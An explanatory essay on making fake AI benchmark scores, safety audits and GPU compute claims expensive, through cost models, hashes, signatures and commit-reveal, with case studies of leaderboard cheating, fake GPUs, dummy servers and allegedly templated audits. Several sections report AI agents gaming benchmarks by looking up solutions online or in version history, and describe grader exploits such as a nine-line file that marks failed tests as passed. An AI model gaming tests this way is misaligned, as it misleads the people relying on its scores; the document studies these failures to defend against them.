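# Making false AI evaluation results and compute claims expensive to produce

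## What is claimed, and what a false claim costs

Outsiders learn much of what they know about an artificial intelligence (AI) system from claims about work they did not watch. A company publishes its model's test score, an auditor signs a report on the company's safety practices, or a data centre operator states how many chips it holds and what they computed last month. Leaderboard maintainers, customers, insurers and regulators have to decide whether to believe these claims, usually without the means to repeat the work. Cryptographers call the party making a claim the prover and the party judging it the verifier; claimant and checker are plainer words for the same roles. Because lying about a computation can cost almost nothing, a checker who wants fewer false claims largely has to make them expensive to produce.

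### A score, an audit report, a statement about chips

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Suppose a company announces that its model answers 94% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, but keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) private. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes this formally as a model with weights W, questions with known answers, and either a published list of the model's outputs or only an average over them. Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether they came from W, so, as the paper notes, a dishonest provider "can simply produce fake outputs or aggregation statistics".

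An audit report covers more and leaves more room for error. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's AI safety law and explain each deviation, and the public gets a redacted copy with a summary. Readers of that copy have to trust that the auditor did the tests and that the company told the auditor the truth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits into four assurance levels by how much the auditor relies on the company's own statements. An auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at level one, the lowest.

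The remaining kind of claim concerns hardware, and a signed version of it is called compute attestation. An operator might state that a site holds 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), and that last month they ran existing models and trained no new ones. This statement makes one claim about which chips exist and another about what they did, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines whether demanding computing tasks leave traces in timing and memory that correlate with real GPU use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aims to establish in more detail what the chips did, including whether they were training a model or running a finished one, which model it was, and when and on which hardware each pass through it took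 place.

### Fabrication, duplication and substitution

Fabrication means reporting work that never took place. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) show how easy this is. They print two small tables of results for a model that classifies the sentiment of texts and ask the reader which came from a real training run and which from a language model, although both are invented. The accompanying description of the training set-up would be no harder to invent. Audit evidence can be fabricated too, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an anonymous, unproven accusation that this happened in ordinary security audits.

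Duplication means counting something real more than once, or passing off someone else's as one's own. For example, someone might present one GPU as ten, a developer might enter one model on a leaderboard under five names, or an auditor might reuse last year's findings for a different client. A duplicated result passes any test that checks only whether the work took place, because the work did take place somewhere.

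In substitution, the claimant does new work but uses less compute than it promised. For example, a customer pays for answers from a large model and receives them from a small one. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market where strangers pay each other to run AI models. It treats substitution as the main temptation once money is involved, and cites research documenting deceptive model claims among paid services. Substitution can also make a benchmark score misleading, when a company tests its best model and then serves its customers a different one.

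### The cost comparison

Four quantities decide whether a fake is worth making:

- H, the cost of the honest work;
- F, the cost of the cheapest fake that the checker would accept;
- V, the cost of checking;
- G, the claimant's gain, meaning what acceptance of the false claim brings that honesty would not have brought.

PaperBench is a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the cost of one full evaluation at about $9,500, most of it fees for the model. This cost is H. If the leaderboard accepts a number typed into a form, F is a minute of typing. If the checker repeats the full evaluation, V is about another $9,500, provided the claimant grants access to the model. G is harder to observe. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that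 companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on tests such as the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, which suggests that a top score is worth at least that much to them.

Write q for the probability that the checker catches the fake, and L for the loss that follows. For a claimant who cares only about expected money, faking pays when

G > F + qL.

This is a cautious way to count, since it lets the cheat keep the gain even after exposure.

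When F is close to zero, only qL can deter a false claim. Illinois law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its safety framework, with an exception for good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a false statement is worth $200,000 to the developer, a $1 million penalty deters it only if the chance of paying that penalty exceeds one in five. At one in a hundred, the expected loss is $10,000. If the statement is worth $5 million, no first penalty is large enough even if detection is certain, and deterrence has to come from other losses, such as lost customers.

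G also depends on the kind of fake. A seller who substitutes a small model for a large one gains the computing cost it avoided, and Lin and Zhang observe that this saving stays below the price of the job as long as honest work is profitable. This limits the gain from substitution in a paid service, so a moderate penalty can exceed it. The gain from a fabricated leaderboard score has no such limit, because it comes from investors or buyers who read the score, and it can be many times H.

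A protective measure is worth having if it raises F or qL above G without raising H or V by as much. Several popular measures fail this test. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to confirm on a checklist that they disclosed training details and computing resources. Honest authors spend time on the form, but someone who made up the results can tick the same boxes, as Keita and Homan point out, so the checklist raises H without raising F. Repeating every submitted evaluation in full would catch most fakes, but it makes V as large as H. A checker who also wants eight runs of each evaluation to average out chance would pay more than $75,000 for a single PaperBench result.

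Keita and Homan's own tool, K-Veritas, does better. A researcher puts two words in front of the usual command, and the program records the code, the printed output and the activity of the processor and GPU. It then sends a short digest of the record to an independent server, which signs it. This barely raises H, but F rises from the effort of editing a text file to that of running a real computation or tampering with the operating system. The protection depends on the size of the run. Keita and Homan argue that an attacker who writes a heavy script to print chosen numbers "does most of the work of real research". That is fair for hardware time but less so for the rest of the work, since a script can keep a GPU busy without producing any findings. One of their published records covers 2 hours and 23 minutes on a single consumer card. At $1.50 an hour, the rate assumed in the Hugging Face article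 for a modest data-centre GPU, a sham run of that length costs less than $4.

### Five tools

The measures that do better than a checklist mostly combine a few standard parts from cryptography.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output. NIST says elsewhere that changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different output. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

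A claimant can commit to a file without showing it by publishing the file's hash. Anyone who sees the file later can hash it and check that the two hashes match. In the scheme of South and colleagues, for example, the provider publishes the hash of its model's weights along with the score, so that a customer can later demand proof that the provider is still using those weights. If the hidden file has only a few possible contents, such as "yes" or "no", a checker can hash each one and see which matches, so the claimant mixes in a random string before hashing.

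A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and whether it has changed since. NIST's *one way hash algorithm* attributes both functions to signatures. If someone edits a signed score from 94.1 to 94.7, the check fails. But an author who holds the key can sign invented numbers, and the check will pass, so Keita and Homan insist that the key stay with a service that has no stake in whether the conference accepts the paper.

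A nonce is a number used only once, which stops a claimant from replaying an old answer. If a checker attaches the number 58213 when asking whether a chip is still running, a recording of yesterday's reply fails because it carries yesterday's number. NIST's *nonce* warns that a nonce is not necessarily unpredictable. A counter qualifies, but a cheat who can guess the next number can prepare the answer in advance.

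To choose what to check, a checker needs a public random value, which nobody can predict or control and everyone can see. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a service that publishes a new 512-bit random string at regular intervals, such as every minute. Each string is signed, time-stamped and linked by hashes to the earlier ones. The stated aim is to keep auditors from biasing a selection and to keep the people being audited from knowing it beforehand. A checker could use Friday's noon value to pick which 50 of 1,000 answers to recompute, provided the claimant committed to all 1,000 before noon. A claimant who saw the value before committing could do honest work on those 50 and invent the rest.

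### Work that is cheap to check, and work that is not

Proof-of-work shows what a checker would ideally have. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a deterrent to junk email, and Adam Back gave it a simple form, Hashcash, in 1997. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) describes it as an exchange. The checker sends a random string σ. The claimant looks for a string x such that the hash of σ followed by x starts with t zeros. The checker computes that one hash and counts the zeros.

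Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^t when the zeros are binary digits, so the claimant needs 2^t attempts on average. This is about a million hashes for t = 20 and about 1.1 trillion for t = 40, and each additional zero doubles the work. The checker still computes one hash. About 37% of claimants will still be searching after 2^t attempts, but no known method beats trying inputs one after another. Because σ is fresh, the claimant can't prepare answers in advance. In the comparison of F, H and V, F equals H, and V is smaller than both by a factor of 2^t.

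Now suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, producing a list of 1,000 letters. A checker with the answer key can quickly count how many are right, but the company also claimed that this particular model chose them. A cheat who has the key can copy it, change 60 answers to wrong ones, and hand in a list that scores 94% and looks genuine. The straightforward way to find out whether the model produced the list is to run the model on the questions again, which takes as much compute as the original run. Lin and Zhang draw the same contrast between hashing and running a model, and add that two honest runs on different hardware can give different answers, so a mismatch does not prove fraud.

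The hash puzzle is a search workload, so most of the computation goes into finding the answer, and checking it takes little. Running a model on a fixed test set is a non-search workload, with no known way to check the result using much less computation than repeating the task. The same is true of most evaluation, model use and training. Requiring a puzzle solution can add computation to each leaderboard entry or help to show that a chip exists, but the solution doesn't show which model answered which question.

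### True claims about poor tests

A score can be false in none of these ways and still be uninformative. According to the Hugging Face article, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline-booking tasks in τ-bench as originally built. Someone could report that 38% truthfully and back it with a signed log, a committed model and a full independent rerun. Keita and Homan concede that their own scheme can verify the numbers from an experiment even if the experiment was badly controlled. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), which grades papers on how fully they report their methods, acknowledges that a paper could earn full marks and still have used the wrong benchmark or a model that had seen the test questions in training.

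Selective reporting is a borderline case of a false claim. A developer who runs an evaluation 20 times and publishes the best result has computed that result honestly, but readers take it as typical. K-Veritas partly addresses this by registering every run it observes, including failed ones, so that the signed record shows how many there were. It cannot register runs made outside its observation.

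To repair the test itself, people have to read the tasks and the transcripts. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, publishes the logs of submissions to its leaderboard. According to NIST, after users discovered a loophole involving the code's version history, they could use those logs to assess how much it had affected the scores.

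## How results, audits and compute claims have been faked

To make faking expensive, a checker needs to know F, the cost of the cheapest fake it would accept. One way to estimate F is to list everything the claimant controls between doing the work and publishing the result. For a benchmark score, this includes the settings of the run, the program under test, the files and websites the program can access, the answers and the report. The checker then estimates the cost of falsifying each item on its own. F is the lowest of these costs, so protecting the other items won't raise it.

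Producing a genuine evaluation result can be expensive. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents (models that act through software tools) on 26 engineering tasks that take them several hours each. It reports average model fees of $105 per attempt for Claude Fable 5.2, which made eight attempts at each task, so its score cost about $21,900 to produce. Nobody has published the cost of the fakes described below, but most required so little that a rough estimate is enough.

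### Submitters who changed the test

Terminal-Bench tests whether agents can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Submitters run the test themselves and send in the results. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs sent in what looked like the top score for its agent, OB-1. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had given OB-1 30 minutes for every task, although the limit for most tasks is five. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. The change required one edit to a settings file and extra computing time.

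The maintainers noticed the extra time when they looked closely at the entry. They believed OpenBlock had misunderstood the rules in good faith, and replaced the score with a footnote until OpenBlock resubmitted. OB-1 soon ranked first again under the correct limits, so it hadn't needed the extra time. The maintainers also clarified their instructions and wrote a checklist for approving entries.

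The next OpenBlock case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In a 2026 update, Terminal-Bench reports that OB-1's program file contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The maintainers removed the agent from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. The maintainers also removed QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, which had uploaded each task's test folder during set-up. QuantFlow says this was left over from adapting its internal testing code, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit. Pilot's upload could have been an accident, but that is an unlikely explanation for OB-1's encryption, which hides the solutions from anyone who searches the file for them. Either fake would take a competent programmer a few hours at most.

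Terminal-Bench calls these cases cheating, meaning that the submitter altered the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gave the agent information about specific tasks. It reserves the term reward hacking for a model that passes a task through a loophole, most often by finding the solution on the internet. The maintainers remove a cheating submission immediately and decide case by case whether the organisation may return. A reward-hacked trial scores zero, but the rest of the submission stands. ForgeCode's agent was a borderline case. It began by writing itself a file of notes, and in several trials it downloaded the solution into that file. The maintainers rescored those trials to zero.

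Submitters must now also provide a transcript of every passing trial, which an AI judge checks for signs of reward hacking. Submitters can contest its findings. Terminal-Bench plans to publish the judge so that submitters can check their entries before uploading them. This would help honest companies catch their models' shortcuts, but it would also let a dishonest company revise a fake until the judge accepts it. Submitters can also invent the transcripts, since they supply them themselves. The rule still raises F, because faking a score now requires a believable transcript for every task the agent supposedly solved, though a language model could do much of that writing.

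A judge that reads transcripts one at a time can also miss a pattern visible only across many, such as the same unexplained string appearing in every run. The research group DebugML built Meerkat to find such patterns by grouping similar transcripts and having an AI agent investigate the suspicious groups. DebugML reports that it used Meerkat to find widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. NIST also warns that reading a sample of transcripts may miss rare cheating.

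### Models that take shortcuts

A submitter can follow every rule and still report a misleading score. When NIST ran models on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer-security challenges, it found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up a solution online, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for the other models it tested. The submitter may not know this has happened, so producing the false score takes them no effort. A penalty can't deter a false claim that the submitter doesn't know is false, but it can give them a reason to read the transcripts before reporting a score.

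The largest count comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI that examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. It calls a pass unearned if the agent didn't solve the intended task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the transcript shows how the agent got around the test, that it chose to do so, and that this affected its grade or was meant to. A program flags suspicious actions in each transcript, a language model gives a verdict, and another tries to overturn it. If they disagree, a different model decides.

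On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the researchers compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had passed. They found violations on 24% of 49 tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and on 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. On 104 tasks for OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The most common shortcut was to read the reference solution in the project's version history. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero, on 96 tasks, for GPT-6 Astra.

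These percentages count a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it contained one, so the share of runs with a violation can be lower. Comparisons between the percentages also need care, because groups of runs differed in their access to the internet and the version history, and because a model that stops taking a shortcut may fail the task, which removes that task from the calculation. The removal of failed tasks explains only a little of the fall between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, since Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

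There is less evidence that the judges are accurate. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. The automated verdicts matched theirs in all 31 cases where the two agreed on the exact category, but those were presumably the easier cases. I would trust the large differences between models more than any single percentage, though even those differences may come partly from how the runs were set up.

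Closing one shortcut often leaves others. The AI developer Poolside found that its own agent was getting reference solutions from version histories. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company removed the histories and then found several more layers of shortcuts, the deepest of which it considered impossible to fix by patching the benchmark. Luo and colleagues met a smaller version of this problem when one patch stopped a recorded exploit from working but an agent could still reach the same solution by another route. They now let agents attempt the repaired task afresh and judge any new passes by the original standard. None of the attempts they evaluated against their final patches reached the protected information, but they tested only three cases.

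Some hosts block the source of the answers instead. According to NIST, Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it cut off access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks and their answers are stored. Terminal-Bench has removed two tasks because their solutions were public, according to its version 4.0 notes. That version also sets an eight-hour limit for every task, which leading models rarely reach. The maintainers did this to reduce random failures, but submitters would now also gain little by extending the limit.

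### Graders that accept invented work

Sometimes the easiest way to fake a result is to exploit the program that scores the answers. BenchJack is an automated system that looks for such exploits. It maps how a benchmark runs and scores an agent, searches for known kinds of flaw, and then builds an attack that earns the highest score it can without doing the tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, allowed it only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. It still reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task, and found 219 flaws.

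A nine-line file made failed tests count as passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs its tests in an environment that the agent can change, then scores the agent on the results without verifying them. The same file works on nearly all the tasks, so faking results on a larger benchmark takes barely any more work, whereas an agent that looks up solutions has to find a new one for each task.

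Wang and colleagues carried out these attacks themselves, so the results don't show how many submitters have used them. They do put an upper limit on F, because a dishonest submitter can do anything the model can do, and more. BenchJack can also suggest repairs and then attack the repaired version. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, this reduced the share of tasks open to attack from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, had no known attack left within three rounds. Even a few percent of tasks left open to attack could matter on a leaderboard where the top entries are a point or two apart.

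Faking a result took even less effort on ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable mock database, cleans them and submits the list. The original grader compared the number of submitted records with the number the agent reported, but never checked whether the records were correct. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested the grader with prepared submissions. The correct records scored 0.987, and so did a set of invented ones. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. Attaching a contradictory report to the correct records lowered the score by 0.398, more than the penalty for submitting no records at all.

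Inventing records like these takes a short script and no AI model. The fix also took little work, because the benchmark generates its data from a known starting number, so the correct list can be regenerated at any time. Correcting the grader alone still left all the models tied, because the software around the model was doing the difficult parts, such as retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100 on the published leaderboard, against 97.5 for Claude and Kimi. When the researchers gave those jobs back to the models and compared the records with the correct list, scores for eight models ranged from zero to 0.974. They kept the old grader as the default in the released benchmark so that others could study it.

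Any host can repeat the useful part of this experiment before launch by submitting a correct answer, an invented answer and an empty file, then checking whether the grader distinguishes between them. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the fault in ComtradeBench.

For many real tasks nobody can regenerate the correct answer so easily, and an invented value may happen to be right. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) instead check where each value came from. If a correct number appears in the agent's answer but not in its inputs or in the output of any command it ran, the agent may have copied or guessed it. All five agent configurations they tested had passing runs with no traceable computation. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all the checks, but the rest did not necessarily involve cheating, because the checks also reject a pass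 if repeated runs give a different result. The researchers acknowledge that if an agent invents a number and prints it with a script, the number looks computed.

Before release, OWE-Bench listed easy ways to fake a score on each task by instructing agents to maximise the score without doing the engineering. In some trials, it also showed them the grader's source code. The final grader runs on a separate system, which receives only the files the agent was asked to produce. After 2,912 scored trials, OWE-Bench checked all the transcripts for attempted exploits and changed eight scores to zero, which did not affect the ranking.

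### GPUs that did not exist, and servers that had left

io.net is a marketplace that rents out GPUs belonging to many different suppliers. In April 2024, its suppliers expected a reward in the company's forthcoming cryptocurrency, and each connected GPU was a reason to be paid. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports the explanation given by the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid. He said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in a sudden spike, and called it a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, some attackers used virtual GPUs that others were selling for the purpose. Others exploited a leak of user IDs to make machines appear on the network's public display. Neither method required a real GPU for each one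 claimed.

io.net's own count fell as it investigated. Earlier reports had put the network at more than 500,000 machines. After running tests, io.net said that 120,000 were verified, then found that attackers had manipulated this number too. It settled on about 12,000 real, active GPUs that could work together. Blocking the fake devices also temporarily disrupted honest suppliers.

Outsiders had reasons to doubt io.net as well as the attackers. Martin Shkreli, an investor with a conviction for fraud, pointed to inconsistent GPU numbers on the company's site, and Protos reports that others found the numbers difficult to verify independently. A large count was also useful to io.net, which had raised $30 million at a $1 billion valuation the month before. The critics may have had their own motives. In response to a claim that Shkreli was preparing a competing product, an io.net executive suggested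 the company was caught up in a personal dispute. Neither account includes an independent count, so even the figure of 12,000 comes only from the company.

A physical inspection can fail in much the same way. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China in breach of export controls. According to the charges, as reported in Fortune (2026), the real servers had already left when inspectors arrived. Prosecutors say that surveillance cameras filmed one of the accused and another person using a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and stick them onto dummy machines. The same dummies were allegedly used again in an audit by the US Department of Commerce. A later article in Fortune (2026) puts their number in the thousands, but empty or inferior boxes and a hair dryer cost a negligible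 amount compared with the value of the real servers.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. According to the indictment, he helped stage the dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to the Commerce Department's officer. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges against him, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The company is not charged and has cut ties with all three defendants.

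In both cases, the checker examined something that was easier to fake than the hardware. io.net's early counts relied on data that each device sent about itself, and the inspectors allegedly relied on labels. The inspectors would have been much harder to fool if they had switched on a few randomly chosen machines and run work on them.

### Audit reports written in advance

The best-known recent accusation about audits concerns Delve, a company that helps other companies obtain security certifications such as SOC 2. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's assessment of whether a company's security measures work as it claims. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who says they worked for a Delve customer, alleges that Delve supplied records of board meetings that never happened, drafted the auditors' conclusions itself and passed the reports to firms that signed them without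 proper checks. Delve denies generating the reports.

The account also alleges that Delve offered a SOC 2 package for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go elsewhere, and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the customer's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit. The writer says that the test never happened and that the customer received only a vulnerability scan. A price far below the cost of the work is a warning that somebody plans to skip it, and a checker can notice such a price without seeing any evidence from the audit.

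The suspicion became public after a spreadsheet linking to Delve's customer reports leaked. Development Corporate, a business blog, relays the investigation's claim that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical passages, including the same grammatical errors. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. That is a reasonable defence of repeated descriptions and definitions, but a much weaker one of repeated test results or of conclusions written before an auditor had seen the evidence, if the documents contain them.

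Several customers have since said they are moving to competitors. *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, says the start-up programme Y Combinator reportedly asked Delve to leave. These commercial decisions do not show that the allegations are true. IANS points out that the companies relying on a flawed certificate could be the ones held liable.

All of this concerns ordinary security audits. There appears to be no established public case of an auditor copying or inventing a report on an AI system's safety, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The alleged copying at Delve came to light because hundreds of reports leaked together and people could compare them, whereas readers of a single redacted AI audit have nothing to compare it with. A regulator that receives all the reports could compare them with little effort.

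### The cheapest fakes on record

The table lists the cheapest way to fake each type of claim, judging by these cases. The entries for graders come from researchers' tests, and the entry for audits is an allegation.

| Claim | Cheapest fake | Evidence that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent achieved this score under the standard rules | Changing a time limit, or giving the agent solutions or tests | Close inspection of the submitted settings and program |
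| A model solved these tasks itself | The model looks up the solutions, at no cost to the submitter | Transcripts of the passing runs |
| A grader confirmed that the work is correct | Invented records with a consistent report, or a short file that overrides the test results | Deliberately false submissions |
| A network has this many GPUs | Virtual GPUs and spoofed devices | Inconsistent public counts and the company's later tests |
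| These servers are in this warehouse | Real serial-number labels on dummy machines | Surveillance video, according to prosecutors |
| An independent auditor tested this company's security | Ready-made evidence and conclusions (alleged) | A leak that let readers compare hundreds of reports |

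## Charging for copies and bulk submissions

Many of these fakes take some effort to make but almost none to reuse. The nine-line file that defeated SWE-bench Verified works on nearly every task, and prosecutors say the same dummy servers stood in for real ones at two inspections. Someone with one good set of results can also enter it under several names. To discourage this reuse, a checker can keep records that expose copies, so that each false claim needs a new fake, and charge for every submission.

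### A record that exposes reuse

A leaderboard host can't recognise a copy unless it has kept something to compare it with. Hashes, signatures and nonces are enough to build a suitable record. For a test of 1,000 questions, it could work like this:

1. The submitter registers a public key. The host replies with a nonce for one submission and the hash of the current test version, including the grader.
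2. Before the run, the submitter hashes the model's weights, and separately the code and settings. It signs both hashes together with the nonce and sends them to the host.
3. The submitter runs the test, attaches a different random string to each of the 1,000 outputs, and hashes each pair. It then hashes these results together two at a time, and repeats this until a single hash remains.
4. The submitter signs a final record containing all these hashes, the nonce and the claimed score.
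5. The host checks the signature, confirms that nobody has used the nonce before, and adds the time of arrival by its own clock. It appends the record to a public log in which every entry contains the hash of the previous one.
6. After the deadline, the submitter reveals the outputs and random strings, and the host checks them against the record and marks them.

Hashing in pairs lets the submitter reveal one output without revealing the rest. To prove that output 417 was in the original list, the submitter supplies that output, its random string and ten other hashes, and the host recomputes the final hash from these.

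Someone has entered one model twice if two entries have the same model hash, and has resent an old record if a nonce is repeated. The hash of the test version shows whether a score came from an earlier, easier version, and the signature stops anyone from submitting under another company's name. The log also makes it harder for the host to alter an old entry, because doing so would change every hash after it. A host could still rebuild the whole log, so outsiders need to keep copies of its latest hash.

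The model's hash needs no random string, because nobody can guess billions of weights and the host wants identical models to produce identical hashes. Short answers are easy to guess, so their hashes do need random strings. These strings also give identical answer lists different hashes, so the host has to compare the answers after the deadline, once both submitters have revealed them. Someone who tests a closed model over the internet can't hash its weights, so the record identifies the model only by name unless the developer signs a statement of which model answered.

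Hosts can also commit to their own material. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes that test writers publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, then reveal a random subset for inspection. A host that did this couldn't quietly change the answer key to favour an entry.

### Copied scores in Bittensor

The record exposes copies after the deadline. If a copier can profit by seeing other people's answers before the deadline, the host has to hide them until everyone has committed. Bittensor, a network that pays strangers in cryptocurrency for AI work, has documented this problem in unusual detail. Its subnets each have their own task, such as generating text or predicting protein structures. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026 and puts the market value of the network's currency, TAO, at $3.4 billion. In each subnet, miners do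 the task and validators score them. Miners and validators each receive 41% of the newly issued currency, and the subnet's owner receives the rest.

For each miner, the network computes a median of the validators' scores, weighted by the TAO each validator has staked. It pays validators partly according to how closely they match this median. Suppose three validators hold 35%, 40% and 25% of the stake and score a miner at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The weighted median is 0.6. A copier who can read all three scores submits 0.6 and can match the median for every other miner the same way, while honest validators will each miss some of the medians.

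Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that the scores have to be public so that people can see that the payments are fair. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, acknowledges that many large validators copied these scores and earned more for their stake than any single honest validator. They also saved the cost of evaluating anyone.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) describes the network's remedy, commit-then-reveal. A validator attaches a random string to its scores and publishes the hash before a first deadline. Between that deadline and a second one, it publishes the scores and the string, and the network checks that they produce the same hash. If they don't, the validator's scores from the previous round remain in effect. Without the random string, a validator whose scores hadn't changed would publish the same hash as before, and copiers would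 know that its old scores were still current.

New subnets now use commit-reveal for weights by default, and Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* puts the shortest delay at about 72 minutes. Validators can also encrypt their weights to unlock automatically at a set time, so they can't refuse to reveal them.

A copier can now see only old scores, so its losses depend on how much the miners' rankings have changed since then. Opentensor simulated a copier with 5% of the stake on 30 subnets, using less than two days of real records, and tried delays of up to about 23 hours. At least one delay pushed the copier's return below the median validator's on 20 subnets, but none of the delays tested did so on the other ten.

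Copying can be worthwhile even when it earns a below-average return. A copier that instead lent its stake to an honest validator would pay an 18% commission and keep 82% of the dividend. Copying is therefore the better choice until its return falls below 82% of the median, and Opentensor found no subnet where this happened. On five of the subnets where delay reduced the profit from copying, the copier still earned about 95% of the median. On those subnets, an honest validator that spends more than 5% of its dividend on evaluation would earn more by copying.

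Longer delays also make the network slower to recognise good new miners. On most subnets where the delay helped, nearly all the benefit came within six hours.

Bittensor's current guide says that the feature makes copying impossible, but it also says that nothing can prevent copying where rankings barely change. The simulation supports the second, more cautious statement. It had only one artificial copier, which didn't adapt its strategy, so real copiers might do better.

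There appears to be no published outside test of the feature. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed almost two years of records from 64 subnets, ending in February 2025, but looked mainly at who gets paid. Validators' rewards correlated strongly with their stake (about 0.80 to 0.95) and less strongly with their agreement with other validators (about 0.50). Lui and Sun suggest paying more for agreement to discourage copying. But the best copiers agree with the median more closely than anyone else, so this change would reward them unless the scores stay hidden until they are out of date. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority of the stake. A few large holders could share scores privately before committing, and the hashes wouldn't reveal it.

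Opentensor proposes another method for tasks such as image generation, where nobody can establish a correct score. Two validators score some of the same miners and some different ones. The network pays them for agreeing on a shared miner, then subtracts however much their scores for different miners agree. Two lazy validators who rate everything "good" agree equally in both comparisons, so the subtraction leaves them with nothing. A validator who can read the other's scores would still profit by copying them, because copied scores match for a shared miner but not for different miners. The method therefore needs hidden scores too.

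### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment stops a submitter from changing answers later, for example after learning which ones the host will check, and it preserves any false answers as evidence. It does not show that the answers are genuine. A submitter can invent 1,000 answers, hash them, sign the hash and later reveal exactly those answers, and nothing in the record will look wrong.

A submitter can also commit to 20 sets of results and reveal only the best. *TRUST* (2026), a design for a network of auditors who vote on whether an AI system's work passes, takes a deposit from each auditor. An auditor who commits but doesn't reveal forfeits the deposit for that round. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for a network that builds and evaluates models, penalises participants whose revealed result doesn't match the hash. A leaderboard that takes no deposits could publish every unopened commitment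 beside the submitter's name, so that readers would know to be suspicious of a score revealed alongside 19 unopened ones.

Searching for copies by model hash will catch accidental duplicates and lazy cheats, but a careful cheat can avoid it in seconds. Changing one weight out of several billion by a tiny amount produces an entirely new hash, while the model behaves the same.

Comparing the models' mistakes works better. Suppose two models each answer 60 of the 1,000 questions incorrectly, and each question has four options. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 3.6 questions and choose the same wrong option on about one. If they share 55 identical wrong answers, one model or its answers probably came from the other. Hard questions mislead many models in the same way, so the host would need to know how many errors unrelated models usually share. Many honest entries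 are also lightly modified versions of the same public model, so a close match is only a reason to ask the submitter about it. A cheat with the answer key can still use a short script to choose a different set of mistakes.

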